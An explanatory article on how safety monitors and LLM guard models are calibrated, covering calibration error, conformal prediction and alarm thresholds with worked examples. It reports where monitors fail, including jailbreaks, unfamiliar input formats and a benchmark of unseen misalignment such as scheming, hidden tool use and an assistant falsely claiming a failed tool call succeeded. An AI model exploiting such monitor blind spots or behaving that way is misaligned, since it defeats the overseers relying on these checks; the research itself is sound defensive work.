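# Conformal prediction and adversarially trained confidence bounds for safety monitors

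## What is a safety monitor, and why is its confidence unreliable?

A safety monitor is a component that scores the inputs, outputs or internal state of another system for danger, and can raise an alarm, block an action or pass the case to a person. Chat services use monitors to screen text, and engineers put them on cars, aircraft and robots to warn of accidents early enough to prevent them. Many modern monitors are neural networks or contain one, and the confidence scores these networks produce are often wrong, especially on inputs unlike their training data. Conformal prediction, from statistics, and adversarial training, from machine learning, are two attempts to replace these scores with something more reliable.

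For language models the usual monitor is a guard model: a second language model, trained to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how such a model yields a number. The network computes a raw score *z* for every word it could produce next. The operator keeps only the raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and rescales them to add up to one:

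$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

On a physical system, the monitor runs alongside the controller. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor for self-driving cars that uses signals from the car's software modules to predict whether the car will collide within the next few seconds. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes an aircraft monitor that predicts the plane's state a quarter of a second ahead and scores that predicted state using data from 50 simulated flights that ended in failure.

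### Thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

Each of these monitors gives a case a single number, the danger score, where higher means more dangerous. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. The miss rate is the share of truly unsafe cases that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

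Even with a low false-alarm rate, most of a guard model's flags can be false alarms if unsafe conversations are rare. Suppose a chat service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them unsafe, and its guard model has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The guard catches 90 of the unsafe conversations but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones.

A better score improves the trade-off. The driving monitor in *Dual Stress* (2026) takes its score from the car's own planner, which continually computes a short path ahead subject to safety constraints. The score measures how tightly those constraints limit the plan, and so how much room for escape is left. Across 2,000 simulated crossing scenarios, the monitor's alarm covered 69% of the collisions that braking could have prevented, compared with 47% for a set of 15 geometric checks. The alarm did not sound when a threat developed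 too quickly for the planner's horizon to register it.

### What a calibrated probability is worth

Choosing a threshold would be easy if danger scores were calibrated probabilities, meaning that they matched observed frequencies. Of 1,000 prompts that a calibrated guard model scores at 0.02, about 20 are unsafe. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 for the operator and a miss is 20 times as bad. For a case with probability *p* of being unsafe, the expected loss is 20*p* without an alarm and 1 − *p* with one, so an alarm is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/21, or roughly 0.05. The operator can let the prompts scored at 0.02 through. But if 100 of those 1,000 turn out to be unsafe, the real probability was 0.10, and those prompts should have set off the alarm.

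The common yardstick for this mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's verdicts into bins by confidence (the probability the model gives its own verdict), take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin *B* by its share of the *N* cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

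For example, a monitor might give 100 verdicts, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.70. If 48 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.80, which is 0.15 below their confidence. If 28 of the 40 are right, their accuracy matches their confidence. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the verdicts, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 points. Overconfidence and underconfidence count equally. A monitor with a low error isn't necessarily useful. A model that gives every prompt the same score, equal to the overall share of unsafe prompts, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

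Guard models do badly on this measure. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. The best average error was 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on replies, and several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven benchmarks held out from training. Average errors ranged from 8.75 points, for the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8. Meta's older Llama Guard 3 was close behind LLaDA-Guard at 9.5. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its average error was 13.8. The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Qwen3Guard 8B was off by 3 points on one benchmark and by 27 on another.

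Errors grow much larger when the format of the input changes. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guard models on logs of AI agents using tools and on cases where the monitor must apply a written policy. Every model was off by more than 30 points on at least one of three such benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had errors of 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and replies, and 39 to 49 points on the unfamiliar formats.

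The two 2026 studies both tested that small model on OpenAI's moderation set. Pham and colleagues report a calibration error of 4.5 points, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8. Lek and colleagues ran the model in its "strict" mode, and much of the gap may come from where that mode draws the line between safe and unsafe. A single calibration figure for a guard model may therefore be misleading.

Recalibration helps, but only partly. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by one constant fitted on labelled examples. When Pham and colleagues applied it to their own retrained guard model, the average error on the unfamiliar formats was 18 points, against about 30 with no calibration step. They reduced the error to 8 points by training the model on each case in several formats and penalising confidence that exceeded its average success rate across them, but they claim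 no robustness to entirely new kinds of harm. *CorrectGuard* (2026) instead uses a second model to predict when the guard model is wrong. The lowest error on unfamiliar datasets was still about 20 points. These second models did remain good at ranking correct verdicts above mistaken ones, so a score can still be useful for ranking verdicts when it is unreliable as a probability.

### Chance and ignorance

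A probability of one half can reflect inherent randomness, called aleatoric uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the second. A car approaching a pedestrian who might step off the kerb faces aleatoric uncertainty, while a guard model given a type of attack absent from its training data faces epistemic uncertainty. A single danger score combines the two kinds without distinguishing them.

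Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this depends on where the data come from. Imagine two places. In place A every label is a fresh coin flip. In place B every label equals one hidden bit, fixed in advance. If all the training data come from A, a million examples leave the uncertainty about B exactly where it started, while a single example from B removes it. If a small fraction of the training data does come from B, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. Collecting more of the same traffic is therefore a poor way to prepare a monitor for rare dangers. (Some researchers would drop the two-way split altogether: *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls it too simplistic for machine learning.)

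A popular way to detect uncertainty is to train several networks and see whether they disagree. Young showed that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, because the disagreement depends more on how the networks were trained than on what the data leave uncertain.

### Why neural networks are overconfident

Ordinary training adjusts a network until it gives the right answers on its training examples, but it doesn't penalise confident answers on other inputs. Miani (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which must return some value even for a picture of a pizza.

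For one large family of networks there is a theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the raw scores are a linear function of the input, *Vx* + *a*. Now take an input *x* and scale it up by a factor α. Beyond some distance the point αx never leaves its region again. From there on, the gap between the raw scores of classes *k* and *r* is

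$$\alpha\,(V_k - V_r)\cdot x + (a_k - a_r),$$

which for almost every direction grows without limit as α grows. The rescaling step turns an ever larger gap into a probability that approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not help, since dividing the gap by a constant only delays its growth.

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It also does not cover the transformers behind most guard models, because they are not piecewise linear. In these cases, the theorem only illustrates the mechanism. The mechanism is more general than the theorem, however. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so it answers both with equal fluency.

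Guard models can also rely on any feature that separates safe from unsafe examples in their training data, even a superficial one. Lek and colleagues attribute this to training on a single verdict word. They paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked guard models to judge only the reply. Qwen3Guard's share of "unsafe" verdicts was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, although the replies were the same. The share barely changed for two models that use separate templates for prompts and replies.

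An adversary can search for such gaps using adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the system err. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example in which a classifier correctly labelled a scathing film review negative, but switched to positive when someone changed "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie". The counterpart for chatbots is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. Liu and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard still classified a set of jailbreak prompts well, scoring 92.8% on a measure combining precision and recall, but its calibration error was 34.9 points.

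### How many unfamiliar dangers a monitor misses

Calibration error does not directly show how many dangerous cases a monitor misses. This is hard to measure for commercial guard models, because developers train them on huge safety datasets and it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 labelled conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests these models on seven kinds of failure excluded from the training set: jailbreaks, deception about missing or failed tools, hidden tool use, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy, and attempts to control the user.

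The researchers set each threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm, and then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged. A guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B flagged 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. On the seven unfamiliar kinds it averaged 38.8%, ranging from 82.7% for controlling behaviour to 0.6% for deception about missing tools and zero for insecure code. The guard model may have failed on the tool cases because every tool call in its training data succeeds and is labelled "safe", whereas in the test cases a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked.

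Feng and colleagues then added detectors that check only whether a conversation resembles the training data. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is according to a language model trained on safe conversations. Another uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal activations are from those that safe training conversations produce, relative to the usual spread of those safe activations. The combined danger score is a weighted sum of the guard model's score and the detector's. To measure the resulting false alarms, the researchers ran the monitors on harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

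| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall, seven unfamiliar failures | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

A gain of seven points is useful, and in another model family a small guard model with detectors matched or beat one 20 times its size without them. Even with that gain, more than half of the unfamiliar failures go undetected, and on insecure code the best combination in the table reached 1.8%. Twenty examples fixed most of the Swahili problem, but only because somebody already knew to look for it. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, at 37.1%, because the five gave nearly the same scores. This fits Young's warning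 about disagreement. The researchers also tested whether variety in the training data helps in its own right. For each kind of failure, they compared one guard model trained on the other six kinds together with six guard models trained on one of those kinds each, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model caught many more cases of hidden tool use and scheming, but for most kinds of failure the two approaches had similar recall.

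The 38.8% figure is better read as a measure of how monitors handle failures that nobody thought to include in their training data. It is not an estimate for commercial guard models, which learn from far more varied data.

### Exchangeability and distribution shift

The Swahili result is an example of a general problem. The 1% false-alarm rate held for conversations like those used to set the threshold, but the operator could not infer from it the rate for other conversations. Statisticians call two sets of cases exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. For example, conversations drawn at random from one week's traffic and split into two sets are exchangeable. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the labelled examples and that of the cases the monitor is used on. It can result from a new language, a new tool format, or moving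 a car from dry roads to snow. Shift can happen by accident, but an adversary causes it deliberately and may choose each input after studying the threshold it has to get past.

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold whose error rate, averaged over cases, stays within a limit the operator picks in advance, provided the labelled examples and the new cases are exchangeable. Adversarial training produces a confidence bound that has held on the worst cases a search could find within a stated set of changes, but this does not prove that the bound holds for every change in the set.

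## How does conformal prediction turn any score into a guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, large enough to contain the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces it to the 1990s, when Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their research group developed it. One of the group's first papers, co-written with Vladimir Vapnik, applied the idea to support vector machines, then a leading kind of classifier. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the full theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Much of the mathematics is older. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives conformal prediction from the same few facts about exchangeable data that underlie rank tests, classical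 methods that use only the order of the observed values.

The original version, full conformal prediction, adds the new input to the training data with a guessed answer, retrains the model, checks whether the guess looks out of place, and repeats this for every possible answer. Retraining the model that many times is impractical for a large neural network. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and uses separate labelled examples to set a threshold. Those examples can't also be used for training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction as the most widely used version.

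### The procedure

The user needs a trained model and a calibration set of *n* labelled examples that the model was not trained on. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score *s*(*x*, *y*), a number saying how badly the candidate answer *y* fits the input *x*, judged by the model. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to *y*.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration example. This gives *n* numbers, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ.
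3. Pick an error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold *q̂*, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

4. For a new input, return every answer that scores at or below the threshold. This is the prediction set:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

Suppose an operator has a guard model, 99 labelled prompts, and a tolerance for error of α = 0.1. Then *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say that score is 0.70. A new prompt arrives and the guard model gives it a probability of 0.85 of being unsafe. The answer "unsafe" scores 0.15 and goes into the set, while "safe" scores 0.85 and stays out. If the guard model had given the prompt a probability of 0.60, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.60, and the set would have contained both answers. The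 operator might send such a prompt to a person. (The same calculation on unsafe examples alone gives an alarm threshold that limits the miss rate.)

When the answer is a number, the usual score is the distance between the candidate and the model's prediction, |*y* − *f*(*x*)|. If a car's software predicts the gap to the vehicle ahead and the 90th smallest error is 3 metres, the prediction set is the predicted gap plus or minus 3 metres. This width is the same on a clear day and in fog. Dividing the error by σ(*x*), the model's estimate of its typical error, makes the interval wider where that estimate is larger. If the threshold on this scaled score is 1.5, the interval extends 1.5σ(*x*) on either side of the prediction, which is 1.5 metres where σ(*x*) is 1 metre and 6 metres where it is 4 metres.

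### Why the sets contain the truth often enough

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α uses only the ranks of the scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives several versions of this proof, the simplest of which follows.

Let *S*ₙ₊₁ be the score of the true answer for the new input. The operator can't compute it, because the true answer is still unknown. If the *n* calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, then so are their *n* + 1 scores, because the same fixed formula produces all of them. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. Shuffling the scores doesn't change their joint distribution, so the new score is as likely as any other to hold a given rank. Its rank is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to *n* + 1.

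If the new score has rank *k* or lower, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores lie below it. The *k*-th smallest calibration score, which is the threshold, must then lie above it, and the true answer is in the set. If the new score has a rank above *k*, at least *k* calibration scores lie below it, the threshold is one of them, and the true answer is left out. So the set contains the truth in exactly *k* of the *n* + 1 equally likely cases. Rounding up adds less than one to (1 − α)(*n* + 1), and therefore

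$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage is exactly 90/100. With 100 examples, *k* is 91 and coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

Ties between scores don't affect the lower bound. If we break them at random, the new score's rank is still equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 values, and a rank of *k* or lower still means that the score is no greater than the threshold. The upper bound can fail, however. If a broken model gives every answer the same score, the threshold equals that score, so the prediction set includes every answer and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess over the upper bound is at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Bellotti and Zhao note that adding a little random noise to the scores removes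 the problem.

The *n* + 1 in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives *k* = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, and coverage is 10/11, or 91%. The 9th smallest score might seem sufficient, since nine of the ten examples score at or below it, but it would cover the new score in only 9 of 11 equally likely cases, or 82%. *Conformal prediction for reliable AI* (Paoletti, 2025) describes the correction as cautious, because the new case also belongs in the list of scores and its unknown score is treated as infinitely bad.

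Sometimes *k* is larger than *n*. With eight examples and α = 0.1, *k* is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, so the method returns every possible answer. To avoid this, the user needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which is 9 for an error rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

### No good model and no known distribution

The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the distribution the examples come from. Both could affect the size of the scores, but not the chance that the new score has a given rank.

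Older prediction intervals do depend on the shape of the distribution. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) illustrates the standard method, which Ronald Fisher described in 1935, with counts made by Emanuel Czuber's students in 1900. For each count, the students drew a ball from an urn of six and put it back, 100 times, and recorded how often ball number 1 came up. The first 19 counts ranged from 10 to 22. Fisher's formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives a 95% interval of 9.55 to 23.51 for the 20th count, meaning a whole number from 10 to 23. The actual count was 16.

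Split conformal prediction can compute an interval from the same numbers without assuming a normal distribution. The "model" here can be the theoretical average of 100/6, or 16.67, which doesn't depend on the 19 counts. The nonconformity score is the distance from that average. For α = 0.05, *k* is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 distances, 6.67, which comes from the count of 10. The interval runs from 10 to 23.33, so it again contains the whole numbers 10 to 23. The two methods agree because the counts are close to normally distributed. The conformal 95% would still hold if they were not, but Fisher's could be wrong.

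A method without such a proof can miss its target coverage by a wide margin. Bellotti and Zhao report experiments comparing split conformal prediction with QD-Soft, which produces prediction intervals without a comparable guarantee. In predicting patients' bone age from medical images, the conformal intervals contained the true age about as often as they should have, but QD-Soft's coverage was far off, especially at high confidence levels.

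The proof requires that the data be exchangeable and that nobody use the calibration set to choose the score. Exchangeability fails when the new cases differ in kind from the calibration examples. The second requirement matters because a network that has partly memorised its training examples gives their true answers unusually low scores, so a threshold taken from those examples would be too low for new ones. A subtler mistake is to train two models, pick the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then calibrate it on the same set. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this voids the guarantee even when the data are exchangeable, because the chosen model may have done better partly by luck on those examples. The remedy is to choose the model on one set of held-out examples and calibrate it on another.

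### A poor model means large sets

Even a bad model can have a 90% coverage guarantee, but its prediction sets become uninformative. Shafer and Vovk distinguish validity (the sets contain the truth as often as they should) from efficiency (the sets are small enough to be useful). Exchangeability guarantees validity, while efficiency depends on the nonconformity score, and so on the model behind it.

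The guard model chooses between two answers, so the true answer scores below 0.5 exactly when the model gives it the higher probability, which means the verdict is right. If at least 90 of the 99 calibration verdicts are right, the 90th smallest score, which sets the threshold, is below 0.5, and no prediction set can contain both answers. Some sets may be empty, because the model can be so unsure that neither answer scores below the threshold. If fewer than 90 verdicts are right, the threshold is 0.5 or higher, and prompts on which the model is unsure get both answers. The higher the threshold, the more prompts get both.

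Suppose a guard model always gives the wrong answer a probability of more than 0.9. The true answers in the calibration set all score above 0.9, so the threshold is above 0.9 as well. The wrong answer scores below 0.1, so it gets into every set, and the right answer gets into 90% of them. The coverage is exactly what the operator asked for, but most of the sets contain both "safe" and "unsafe", so they don't show which one the prompt is.

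A model whose scores are pure random noise does about as badly. Angelopoulos and Bates consider this case, in which the prediction set is a random sample of the possible answers. Each answer's score behaves like one more draw from the same noise, so by the rank argument each answer has a 90% chance of being included. In an image task with 1,000 classes, the average set would contain 900 of them. With a good model, the set may contain one class for a clear photograph and several for a blurred one, so its size shows the user how uncertain the prediction is.

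The user can also increase coverage by accepting larger sets. Lowering α raises the threshold, which can add answers to the set but never removes any. At α = 0 the set contains every possible answer, so the guarantee is useless.

For language models, the guarantee can require discarding true information. One method breaks a model's answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score, and deletes those that score above a conformal threshold. The threshold is calibrated so that the remaining claims are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) studies a version for multi-step reasoning, which also deletes any claim that depends on a deleted one. The existing risk score was a hand-made formula based on how often a claim recurred when the model answered the same question several times.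 At error rates below 10%, filtering with this score deleted up to 60% of the true claims.

Hittesdorf and colleagues replaced the formula with a simple statistical model that learns to combine several features of each claim. They trained it through a smooth approximation of the whole conformal procedure, which let them adjust the score directly to keep more true claims. After training, they went back to the exact procedure, which preserves the guarantee. The learned score kept up to 141% more true claims than the hand-made one on competition mathematics problems, and up to 61% more on a broader set of questions. The guarantee alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful a conformal system is, because two systems with the same coverage can differ more than twofold in how many true claims they keep.

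### One calibration set may be unlucky

The 90% in the example is marginal coverage, an average over all new cases and all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. It is not a guarantee about any single case. An operator usually draws one calibration set, computes one threshold, and uses it for months. If the 99 prompts happened to be easy, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90% for as long as the threshold is in use.

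How far off it can be is known exactly, provided the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Imagine replacing each calibration score by its percentile among all the scores that the true answers would get in the whole population. If there are no ties, these percentiles are *n* random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage that a threshold delivers on future cases is simply the threshold's own percentile. So the long-run coverage has the distribution of the *k*-th smallest of *n* such numbers, which is the Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. When (1 − α)(*n* + 1) is a whole number, its mean and variance are

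$$\text{mean} = 1-\alpha, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, coverage follows Beta(90, 10). The standard deviation is the square root of 0.09/101, or about 0.03, so coverage of 87% or 93% would be ordinary. With 999 examples, the distribution is Beta(900, 100) and the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

| Calibration examples | Threshold (α = 0.1) | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
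|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | largest score | 0.090 | 23% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 0.030 | 6% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.009 | under 0.001% |

The spread shrinks with the square root of *n*, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

A large calibration set makes any shortfall below 90% coverage small, but it doesn't make a shortfall unlikely. With 99 examples, about 46% of calibration sets give a long-run coverage below 90%. An operator who wants more assurance can raise the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 94th, which cuts the chance of falling below 90% to about 6%. Average coverage rises to 94%, and the prediction sets get larger. This is often the better choice for a safety monitor, because the operator uses only one threshold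 and gets no benefit from the higher coverage that other calibration sets would have given.

Full conformal prediction offers no such control over unlucky training sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed an artificial score for which the average coverage is still at least 1 − α, but for a share of training sets close to α, the prediction sets never contain the truth. They describe the score as highly degenerate, and nobody would use it in practice. But it proves that a method can meet its average guarantee and still fail completely on about one training set in ten when α = 0.1.

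### Conformal p-values

The same rule has a second form, which comes from hypothesis testing. A p-value measures how surprising an observation would be if some assumption were true. Here the assumption is that *y* is the right answer for the new input, so that the pair (*x*, *y*) is exchangeable with the calibration examples. The conformal p-value of *y* is the share of scores that are at least as bad as its own, counting the new score itself:

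$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : S_i \ge s(x,y)\,\}}{n+1}$$

For the earlier prompt, which has a 0.85 probability of being unsafe, the answer "safe" scores 0.85. If 4 of the 99 calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. The answer "unsafe" scores 0.15, and if 61 calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is 62/100, or 0.62.

Keeping every answer with a p-value above α gives the same prediction set as the threshold. For *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, the p-value is above 0.1 when at least ten calibration scores are at or above the candidate's. The ten highest calibration scores are the 90th to the 99th smallest, so this happens exactly when the candidate's score is no higher than the 90th. In general, an answer's p-value is at most α when at least (1 − α)(*n* + 1) calibration scores lie below its own score, which means that its score is above the *k*-th smallest.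 By the coverage guarantee, the true answer therefore has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α.

The added 1 in the formula serves the same purpose as the *n* + 1 in the threshold. Without it, an answer with a score higher than all 99 calibration scores would have a p-value of zero, and the user would reject it however small α was. Under exchangeability, the true answer has the highest of the 100 scores in one case out of 100, so a user who asked for an error rate of 0.1% would get 1%. With the added 1, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, so at an error rate of 0.1% the user never rejects an answer.

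An advantage of p-values is that the user can compute them before choosing α. In the example, the set excludes "safe" for any α of 0.05 or more and includes it for any smaller α. Shafer and Vovk use this threshold to measure confidence in a single answer, which here would be 95% for "unsafe". The p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that the prompt has a 5% chance of being safe, because the p-values of the two answers add up to 0.67 and probabilities would have to add up to 1.

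## How is an alarm threshold set to limit missed dangers?

A prediction set can contain both "safe" and "unsafe", which leaves it unclear whether to sound an alarm. A safety monitor therefore needs a single threshold on its danger score. Conformal prediction can provide a threshold that limits the miss rate if the operator calibrates only on unsafe examples, or one that limits the false-alarm rate if the operator uses only safe examples.

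### The miss-rate rule

Suppose an operator will accept a miss rate of at most ε. The operator collects *n* unsafe examples that played no part in training, computes the danger score of each, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon (n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The monitor raises an alarm on every case that scores at or above the threshold.

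The rank argument behind conformal prediction also proves this rule. The monitor misses a new unsafe case only when its score is below the threshold, which means that its rank among the *n* + 1 scores is *k* or lower. If the case is exchangeable with the *n* examples and no scores tie, then

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

Ties don't break the limit, because a case that ties with the threshold sets off the alarm.

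With 99 unsafe prompts and ε = 0.05, *k* is 5. If the fifth smallest score is 0.31, the guard model flags every prompt that scores 0.31 or more, and on average it misses 5% of unsafe prompts. The calculation uses only unsafe prompts, so it doesn't limit false alarms. If a third of safe prompts also score 0.31 or more, the guard model flags all of them.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo and colleagues (2021) designed warning systems for robots that are guaranteed to miss less than a fraction ε of the situations that would turn unsafe without corrective action. They focused mainly on needing few examples, since unsafe situations can be very expensive to collect.

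### How many unsafe examples the rule needs

The rule works only if *k* is at least 1. As with prediction sets, this requires at least 1/ε − 1 examples, but here they must all be unsafe. With fewer, the monitor can keep to the limit only by raising an alarm on everything, because even a threshold at the lowest of the *n* scores misses a new unsafe case with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is then above ε. Setting the threshold slightly lower would help by an unknown amount, because the data don't show how far below the lowest known score the next one might fall.

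As with coverage, the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent examples and the threshold set at the lowest score, the long-run miss rate is above 1% for 37% of calibration sets and above 2% for 14% of them. The long-run rate exceeds ε only if all *n* calibration scores lie above the lowest fraction ε of the population of unsafe scores, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, the operator needs enough examples to reduce this probability to 0.05.

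| Limit on the miss rate | Unsafe examples needed, on average over calibration sets | Unsafe examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that thresholds of this kind and their minimum sample sizes are older than language-model monitoring. They come from Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that limits one type of error with high probability and then tries to minimize the other.

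Few operators have 299 recorded disasters of the kind they want to prevent, so most get unsafe examples from simulators or from people paid to attack the system. The guarantee then applies to real dangers only to the extent that they resemble the simulated or staged ones.

### Limiting false alarms

Safe examples are usually plentiful, which makes it easier to set a limit on false alarms. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the operator takes *m* safe examples and sets the threshold at their ⌈(1 − α)(*m* + 1)⌉-th smallest danger score. The monitor raises an alarm only when a case scores above the threshold. This is the same as computing a conformal p-value for each case against the safe examples and raising an alarm when it is α or less. With fewer than 1/α − 1 safe examples, the monitor never raises an alarm.

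Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied this rule to screening emails for phishing and spam. They fine-tuned a small BERT classifier for the task and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to return a probability of phishing. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with α = 1%, and compared the result with an ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set.

| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Caught, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Caught, conformal threshold |
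|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept false alarms below 1% for all three models, but it worked poorly for GPT-4o. The model returned only ten distinct scores, so many emails had the same score and no threshold could separate them. As a result, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was far below the permitted rate, and it missed almost half of the malicious emails. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times per email with some randomness and averaged the answers, the number of distinct scores rose to 105. The conformal threshold then caught 73.2% of the malicious emails at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

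Claude's 4.0% false-alarm rate under the ordinary threshold probably arose because the method put the threshold on the wrong side of a block of tied scores. Bad luck in the validation sample is a less likely cause. The sample held 1,705 legitimate emails, so at a true rate of 4%, about 68 would have set off the alarm, while a 1% target allows 17. The result is weaker evidence for conformal prediction than it looks, since a more careful ordinary threshold might have closed most of the gap. The conformal rule does handle ties correctly without extra care, however.

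The guarantee assumes that the legitimate emails used for calibration are exchangeable with future ones. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed legitimate emails are not a random sample, because an email gets that label only after a filter, an analyst or a customer has cleared it. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of malicious emails caught.

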